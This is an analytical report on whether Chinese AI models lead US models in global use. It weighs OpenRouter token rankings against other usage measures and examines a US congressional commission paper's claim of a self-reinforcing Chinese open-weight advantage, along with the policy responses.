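| Open-weight models on a company's own computers | Chinese, probably | The leading US models are mostly closed, and Chinese models lead in downloads |

Outside China, the largest known gap between OpenRouter traffic and overall AI use comes from customers who buy directly from model developers. OpenAI had 8.9% of OpenRouter's tokens, or roughly 0.1 trillion, on the one day in January for which figures survive. Its own API had averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October, so OpenRouter carried only about 1% of OpenAI's API traffic. The Chinese models' lead of 1.18 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 February equalled little more than three hours of OpenAI's API traffic at the October rate.

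Chinese developers also sell directly to customers abroad, and no comparable figure exists for those sales. But a US company that wants Claude or GPT probably already has a contract with the developer or with a cloud provider such as Microsoft. A company that wants to try four Chinese models has more reason to use a router than to open four accounts with companies in China.

Self-hosting has the opposite effect. When a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, OpenRouter doesn't count the tokens. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some US users of Chinese models do this. Wang and Siler-Evans, whose data on website visits also miss self-hosted use, conclude that the omission probably makes the Chinese share look too small. Nobody has a reliable count of self-hosted tokens, some of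 which come from US open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Use inside China could put Chinese models ahead worldwide. OpenAI cut off its service there in July 2024, so nearly all of China's official total of 140 trillion tokens a day must have gone to Chinese models. The published figures for Google, OpenAI and Microsoft add up to 52 trillion a day. US models could still have been ahead in March if ChatGPT, Anthropic, Meta and growth since October added more than 88 trillion a day, which is possible.

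Chinese models may therefore have led the world in tokens in early 2026, as CGTN wrote in its headline. But the evidence for that is the official Chinese total, not OpenRouter's rankings, and the lead would mostly reflect heavy use in China. Readers were likely to conclude from the headline that people in other countries had switched to Chinese models, but the Chinese total is little evidence of that.

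### Website visits, downloads and other routers

Other measures of adoption point in different directions because each covers a different group.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | US share | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | ≈7% | 93% | Apps, APIs and self-hosting |
| Downloads of new open models | Year to about autumn 2025 | 17% | 15.8% | All closed models |
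| Tokens on Vercel, a rival router | July 2026 | At least 36% | – | Everything outside Vercel |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, nine most-used models | 20–26 July 2026 | 57% of the platform | 4% of the platform | Everything outside OpenRouter, and its smaller models |

Wang and Siler-Evans used estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb to track visits from 135 countries to seven US and thirteen Chinese services. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months. By August it had fallen to about 7%, although Chinese services had more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and 20% in 11. They made the largest gains in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China.

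Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge that their data leans towards everyday users because it leaves out APIs, while OpenRouter's data has the opposite bias. Both results can be right, since a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day may use fewer tokens in a year than a coding agent uses in one task. The visit data ends six months before Chinese models overtook US models on OpenRouter in February, so it can't rule out a later shift among the public.

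Chinese models led in downloads before they led on OpenRouter. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, cites ATOM project data showing that Chinese models passed US models in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025. Seven of the site's ten most-downloaded models in late 2025 were Chinese. VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025) quotes the Financial Times on a study by MIT and Hugging Face that found the narrower lead in the table.

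These counts exclude Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models because nobody can download them. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model once and run it for a year while another's software may download it again every day. According to Luong, the most-downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance model for captioning video, whereas large models lead OpenRouter's rankings. Downloads are good evidence that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, but they can't show how those models compare with closed ones.

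Vercel is the closest comparison to OpenRouter because its customers are also developers who can choose between models. In July, four Chinese AI companies accounted for 36% of Vercel's tokens, well below the Chinese share on OpenRouter. That figure excludes Chinese models hosted by other companies, which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably due to differences between the two services' customers. With a gap this large, neither service can be treated as representative of all developers.

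### The claim that 80% of startups use Chinese models

A much-repeated estimate from outside OpenRouter seems to confirm the Chinese lead. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, told The Economist in 2025 that among startups seeking investment from the firm and using open-source models, about 80% were using Chinese ones.

Other sources soon dropped the qualification. VC Cafe applied the figure to the AI startups pitching to a16z, and Luong's paper gave it as a rough estimate that 80% of US startups build on Chinese models.

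Casado later corrected this reading. According to CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, the 80% applied only to the 20–30% of applicants that used open models at all. The share of all applicants using Chinese models was therefore

- 0.80 × 20% = 16% at the low end
- 0.80 × 30% = 24% at the high end

So between a sixth and a quarter of the startups approaching one investor used a Chinese model, perhaps alongside US ones. That was still a notable share for 2025, and close to the 16% of US companies' OpenRouter tokens that went to Chinese models in the second half of the year, though the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of tokens.

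### OpenRouter as an early sign

OpenRouter's data is useful for studying how developers choose between models because it covers hundreds of models from competing companies and is published daily. Developers can switch models easily, so a better or cheaper one can gain traffic within days, whereas a large company with a year-long contract would take much longer to react.

OpenRouter lists several institutions that have used its data. A US government centre that evaluates AI models used request counts as one measure of adoption, and economists from MIT and Boston University studied how customers substitute one model for another. The data suit the economists' study particularly well because it is about choices made on the platform.

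If OpenRouter is an early sign, other measures should later move in the same direction, and some did. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel jumped in May, about three months after Chinese models first led on OpenRouter. Ramp's figure for model-serving platforms grew by about a third between January and July. But Hugging Face downloads had shifted toward Chinese models six months before OpenRouter's rankings did, so they were an earlier sign of Chinese gains among developers.

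Much of the press coverage can't confirm that OpenRouter traffic represents AI use worldwide, because it relies on OpenRouter's figures. This includes the reports by CNBC and Bloomberg, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which reported in July that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models, and Michigan Public's report that DeepSeek's share had grown from about 9% to nearly 20% since January.

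Easy switching also makes OpenRouter traffic a noisy measure of AI use, as the collapse of the Chinese lead at the end of February showed. Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of users who started with a model in the same month. About 40% of the users who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. DeepSeek's groups were less stable, but some of the users who left came back after a few months, perhaps because they found the alternatives worse or more expensive.

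A single week in first place is therefore weak evidence of what other companies will do, much weaker than the steady rise in Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies use, from 4.5% in early 2025 to more than half in July 2026.

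## The US commission's paper and the claim of a self-reinforcing advantage

On 23 March 2026, Reuters reported that, according to an advisory body of the US Congress, China's open-source AI had a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage". The phrase does not appear in the paper behind the story, nor does the paper's argument rely on OpenRouter's rankings. Use on OpenRouter probably did little to improve Chinese models in early 2026, because the data and money often went to other companies and developers could easily switch models. Chinese models as a group have still led every week since late April, although the most-used model has changed several times.

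### The paper and the Reuters report

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on what the economic relationship with China means for national security. Ngor Luong, a policy analyst on its staff, wrote *Two Loops* at the commission's request. According to the paper's disclaimer, publication does not necessarily mean that the commission or any of its members endorse it.

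Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026) presented the paper's findings as the commission's own. The word "self-reinforcing" does not appear in the paper or its endnotes. The closest wording is a key finding that China's open-model strategy and its manufacturing dominance are "mutually reinforcing". Reuters also interviewed the commission's vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, who said that a US-Chinese gap in robots and other physical uses of AI "compounds itself" over time. The phrase "self-reinforcing advantage" may have come from that interview or from a press statement.

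Reuters also made the link to OpenRouter, saying that Chinese models "now dominate worldwide usage rankings on platforms like HuggingFace and OpenRouter", without attributing this to the commission. Luong cites OpenRouter only once, in an endnote to an appendix on the difficulty of measuring AI use. The endnote supports a warning that Chinese government token totals are not comparable with US data. Luong consulted the rankings on 8 December 2025, just after a week in which none of the nine named models was Chinese.

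The original wire story by Chen, *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, says one of the paper's main points was that Chinese AI was overtaking US models in data collection. The paper does not compare how much data the two countries collect, but it does compare training data and puts the United States ahead by a shrinking margin.

### The two loops

Luong describes a digital loop and a physical loop. The digital loop has three steps:

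1. Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge little, so the models spread.
2. Users adapt the models, and other developers build on the results.
3. The improved models attract more users.

The physical loop runs through China's factories, logistics companies and robot makers:

1. Cheap open models allow these companies to use AI in their daily operations.
2. Their operations produce data that nobody could collect from the web.
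3. The data improve the models, which the companies can then use for more tasks.

Small, specialised models connect the loops. A factory might take an open model, train it on pictures from its own production line and use it to spot faulty products. Adapting a model this way takes far less computing power than training a leading one, so Luong argues that US limits on chip exports do little to slow it.

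The evidence for the digital loop comes mainly from Hugging Face, where developers had published more than 100,000 models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. Luong also gives examples of Chinese companies building on one another's work. DeepSeek made a reasoning model from an Alibaba model, and ByteDance made its popular video-captioning model from another Alibaba model. These examples support the first two steps of the loop well, but they don't show that the improvements brought more users to the original models.

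The evidence for the physical loop is thinner. The main example is a factory in Guangdong, where data from high-definition cameras helped AI inspect products. According to Huawei, which sells the 5G equipment used for such systems, this reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. These figures show a benefit to one factory, but not that its data reached a model developer or improved the next model.

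Luong acknowledges several obstacles. Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data between companies, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

Luong also concedes that the spread of Chinese models had "not yet clearly translated into market share gains" in applications such as chatbots and video generators. In December 2025, GitHub Copilot, a US coding assistant, had 304.1 million visits, while Baidu's Comate had 1.85 million. AI agents were an exception. Nano AI, from China's Qihoo 360, had 189.4 million visits, compared with 13.5 million for the leading US product. The concession matters because applications offer many of the ways to earn money from AI, and the digital loop is much weaker if wide use brings in little money.

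### What a self-reinforcing advantage requires

An advantage is self-reinforcing if use of a model leads to further use, by making the model better or cheaper. Suppose that each additional token of use eventually brings about g more tokens in this way. An initial increase of U tokens then grows to

U × (1 + g + g² + …) = U / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. With g at 0.1, an increase of 10 trillion tokens ends up at 11.1 trillion. With g at 0.5, it ends up at 20 trillion. If g is 1 or more, use keeps growing until something else stops it.

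The value of g depends on how much data and money reach the developer, how much these improve the model and how many users the improvement attracts. If any of these is close to zero, so is g. Luong does not estimate g, and no one can calculate it from OpenRouter's token counts. Even if g were zero, a country could keep a lead for years if its companies kept charging less.

OpenRouter's data is particularly unlikely to show the physical loop, because that loop depends on small models. The Chinese models that led OpenRouter's rankings in February had between about 200 billion and a trillion parameters. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that companies are most likely to run small models on their own computers, where OpenRouter can't measure their use.

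### What reaches the developer

The company that hosts a model receives the prompts, and for a closed model this is usually the developer or a cloud company working with it. Chan (2026) explains in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that data from closed models go back to the companies that serve them, while customers can run an open model on their own computer or on a cloud platform. When a US host runs GLM-5 for a US customer, Z.ai normally receives neither the prompts nor the payment. On this point, the feedback argument favours closed models, most of which were American in early 2026.

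Before Chinese developers publish a model's weights, they can learn more from how people use it. When Z.ai tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha, nobody else had the weights, so the prompts must have gone to Z.ai or a company working for it. If the terms allowed Z.ai to keep the prompts, it could have used them to improve GLM-5, but it released the model within a week, which left little time for training.

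Revenue from OpenRouter in February was too small to pay for new models. In MiniMax M2.5's best week, its 2.83 trillion tokens cost customers about $1.0 million at list prices without caching. Even if MiniMax had served every token itself, its gross margin of 25.4% would have left a gross profit of about $250,000. A year at that rate would have produced about $13 million in gross profit, roughly 5% of the company's adjusted net loss for 2025.

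By late November, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 had processed 100 trillion tokens in a single week. At DeepSeek's prices for V3.2, customers would have paid about $29 million for that without caching, or $9.5 million with 80% of the input cached. The newer model's price may differ, and other hosts may have received part of the money, but use on OpenRouter could still contribute far more to a model developer's budget at the end of the year than in February.

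US models still earned more from the type of task that users spent the most on. According to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), that was writing software, which accounted for 16.2% of spending on OpenRouter in November. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

From this one type of task alone, Kimi earned about 1.6% of all spending on the platform, while it processed about 1.9% of all tokens. Income from other tasks probably raised its share of spending above its share of tokens. In April, by contrast, Chinese models as a group had about half of the tokens but no more than about a fifth of the spending.

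Heavy use can also lower a host's costs by keeping its hardware busy, which can let it cut prices and attract more customers. This is probably the most direct way for OpenRouter traffic to reinforce itself. But the savings go to whichever company runs the model, including US hosts.

### What derivatives return

When developers publish a derivative, the original model's developer can study it and copy what works. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that there were more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives by August, three times the number in Luong's paper. Alibaba probably learned little from most of them, since many are only compressed copies or versions adapted to one narrow task. A company that adapts a model for its own product can also keep the result private if the licence allows it.

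The exchange of methods between Chinese developers has clearer benefits. Z.ai's use of DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5 fits the second step of the digital loop, but Z.ai could use the method because DeepSeek had published it, and could have done so even if nobody had used DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter. US companies can read the same papers, so shared methods give Chinese developers an advantage only if they use them better than US companies do.

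Meta's experience is evidence against a strong loop. Its Llama models were an early favourite among developers who wanted open weights, so they should have benefited from the same feedback, but Qwen overtook them in derivative models and total downloads. Wide use of an open model can also help its competitors as much as its developer. Luong reports that Meta moved towards closed models partly because Chinese developers, particularly DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work.

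The same is true within China. Qwen's models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August, about seven times as many as Google's open models and 13 times as many as Meta's. Yet no Qwen model was among OpenRouter's top nine in the second half of November or the first week of December, though Qwen's use may have been spread over many versions.

### How easily users leave

If users stay with a model, an early lead can last even when the model stops improving. The retention figures from Aubakirova and colleagues are the best evidence on this for OpenRouter. They counted users as retained in any later month they returned, even after a break.

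Most groups shrank quickly, but a few lasted longer, including the people who started using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in July 2024. Aubakirova and colleagues call the longer-lasting groups "foundational cohorts". They argue that these users had found the first model able to do a particular job, built their software around it and then had little reason to switch. This explanation is a guess based on the retention curves, because the study had no access to prompts.

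Even in their most loyal groups, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each kept only about 40% of users into the fifth month, an average loss of about 17% a month.

DeepSeek had no stable group of this kind, although its models were very popular. Some users left and later came back. Activity rose again around the third month among people who started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, and around the second month in a group that started with a version of V3 in July. Their return is a good sign for DeepSeek, but they had also shown that they could leave.

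On this evidence, closed US models had the most loyal users. But the data end in November 2025, before the releases that put Chinese models ahead, and the discussion of retention does not cover MiniMax, Moonshot AI or Qwen. The study also found that MiniMax went from no traffic to a substantial amount within three months, which it cited as a sign of "low switching friction".

### Changing leaders and a lasting national lead

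The most-used model on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2026. The table shows the leader in selected periods, with volumes in trillions of tokens. The October figures come from Chu and from Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Most-used model | Developer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January–6 February | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 0.86 |
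| 15–21 February | MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 2.83 |
| 20–26 March | MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi | 3.28 |
| 30 March–5 April | Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | Alibaba | 4.6 |
| 11–17 May | Hy3 preview | Tencent | – |
| 7–13 September | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 18.2 |
| 5–11 October | V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 41 |
| 19–25 October | V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 33.6 |
| 30 November–6 December | V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 85.9 |

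Six Chinese developers had the most-used model at some point between February and October, but most did not turn first place into lasting dominance. MiniMax M2.5 had about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-February. In the week of 16–22 November, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash was seventh with 4.29 trillion tokens, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026). That was more than M2.5 had processed in its best week, but only 2% of a much larger total.

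DeepSeek is the main exception. Its models have been first every week since 5 October, and it kept the lead when its users moved from V4.1 Flash to the 1017 version. Aubakirova and colleagues had already attributed DeepSeek's long success to frequent new versions. Nine weeks in first place is longer than MiniMax M2.5's five, but still a short period on which to base a claim of permanent advantage.

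These changes are consistent with a lasting national lead, because a developer who moves from MiniMax to DeepSeek leaves the Chinese total unchanged. The retention figures don't show where departing users went. Testing for loyalty to Chinese models as a group would require knowing whether people who leave one Chinese model choose another more often than new customers choose a Chinese model.

A national lead can also last without any loyalty or feedback. If six Chinese developers and three US ones each had the same chance of releasing the next favourite, a Chinese model would be the favourite two thirds of the time, however quickly users moved on. Tunguz describes a similar pattern, in which each group of releases attracts new traffic and changes the order of the leading developers.

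Changes in the lead are another reason to doubt a strong loop. A compounding advantage should widen over time unless something interrupts it, but the Chinese total went from 14.1 times the US total in late July to 2.8 times in September, when OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna led the rankings. The ratio has swung widely since. Prices and individual releases explain these swings better than a steady build-up of data does.

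### The case for the commission's argument

A defender of *Two Loops* could reply that the loops work across China's whole AI industry, so MiniMax's decline would matter little if DeepSeek and Z.ai learned from its methods and gained its users. Since the two breaks in spring, the Chinese lead has lasted 32 weeks, through several changes of leader. One would expect this if Chinese developers shared improvements faster than they lost customers to US companies.

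Progress since the paper came out also supports this view. In July, Chan wrote that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked almost as good as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a US developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

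But better models confirm the digital loop only if wide use helped improve them. The committee attributes much of the progress to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from US models. If so, part of the improvement came from access to US models and owed little to the popularity of Chinese ones. Chan considers the gap too narrow for distillation alone to explain and gives much of the credit to Chinese talent and investment, which, like distillation, can improve models without a feedback loop.

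Cheap Chinese models could also gain an advantage by reducing US companies' revenue, which would leave those companies less to spend on their next models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists the aim of undermining US companies' revenue among five reasons for China's strategy. There was little sign of lost revenue by June, when Anthropic's customers on Vercel were spending about 19% more than in May, despite the growth of Chinese models there.

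The physical loop is therefore the best case for the thesis, but OpenRouter doesn't measure it. Kuiken told Reuters that the compounding had already begun in robotics. Evidence for that would have to come from factories and might show, for example, that companies with more operating data build better models and then use AI more widely.

### Pressure to close the models

The digital loop also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights, and Alibaba has begun to hold some back. The change took only a few months:

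- On 3 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights the following week. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, reported that MiniMax had similar plans for its new model.
- On 7 August, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight model.
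- In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and kept its weights private, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

The House Homeland Security Committee found that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also cited reports that the Chinese government had considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

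Closing a model strengthens one half of the argument and weakens the other. The developer keeps more of the prompts and revenue, so each user contributes more to the next version. But other companies can no longer host or adapt the model, which slows its spread and the exchange of improvements that Luong describes. Alibaba's decision suggests it expected to gain more from paying customers than from another widely copied flagship. Models already public remain available, so a policy change would mainly affect future versions.

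### The response in Washington

Luong offered topics for Congress to consider rather than formal recommendations. One was whether Chinese models on US platforms such as Hugging Face should have to meet transparency or reciprocity rules, since the models benefit from foreign users' contributions while Chinese law restricts the export of data. Another was whether the Genesis Mission, a US programme that applies AI to science through 17 national laboratories, should be extended to manufacturing.

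In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission covered related subjects in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which has one chapter on how China turns data into assets and another on its bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Outside government, Williams (2026) also raised concerns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warning that the US strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

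The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, three US companies that use Chinese models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees recommended, among other measures, building a competitive American open-weight model, tracking where companies use Chinese ones and penalising developers who copy US models through distillation.

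The House Homeland Security Committee bases its case on dependence, which can arise without a feedback loop. It compares Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment was cheap and worked well, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it from US networks. The committee argues that models could be even harder to replace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

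The comparison fits some customers much better than others. A developer using a standard model through OpenRouter can often switch by changing a name in the request, while a company that has trained a Chinese model on its own data and built a product around it may need months. OpenRouter's figures mostly reflect the first kind of customer, so even enormous volumes are weak evidence of dependence.

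In August, nearly 200 US start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association opposed restrictions in a letter to the US government, defending their access to Chinese open-weight models. People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) called the letter a vote of confidence in China's open-source AI. The start-ups argued more narrowly that US developers need continued access to open models from around the world, which a company can want even if it doesn't depend on any particular Chinese model.
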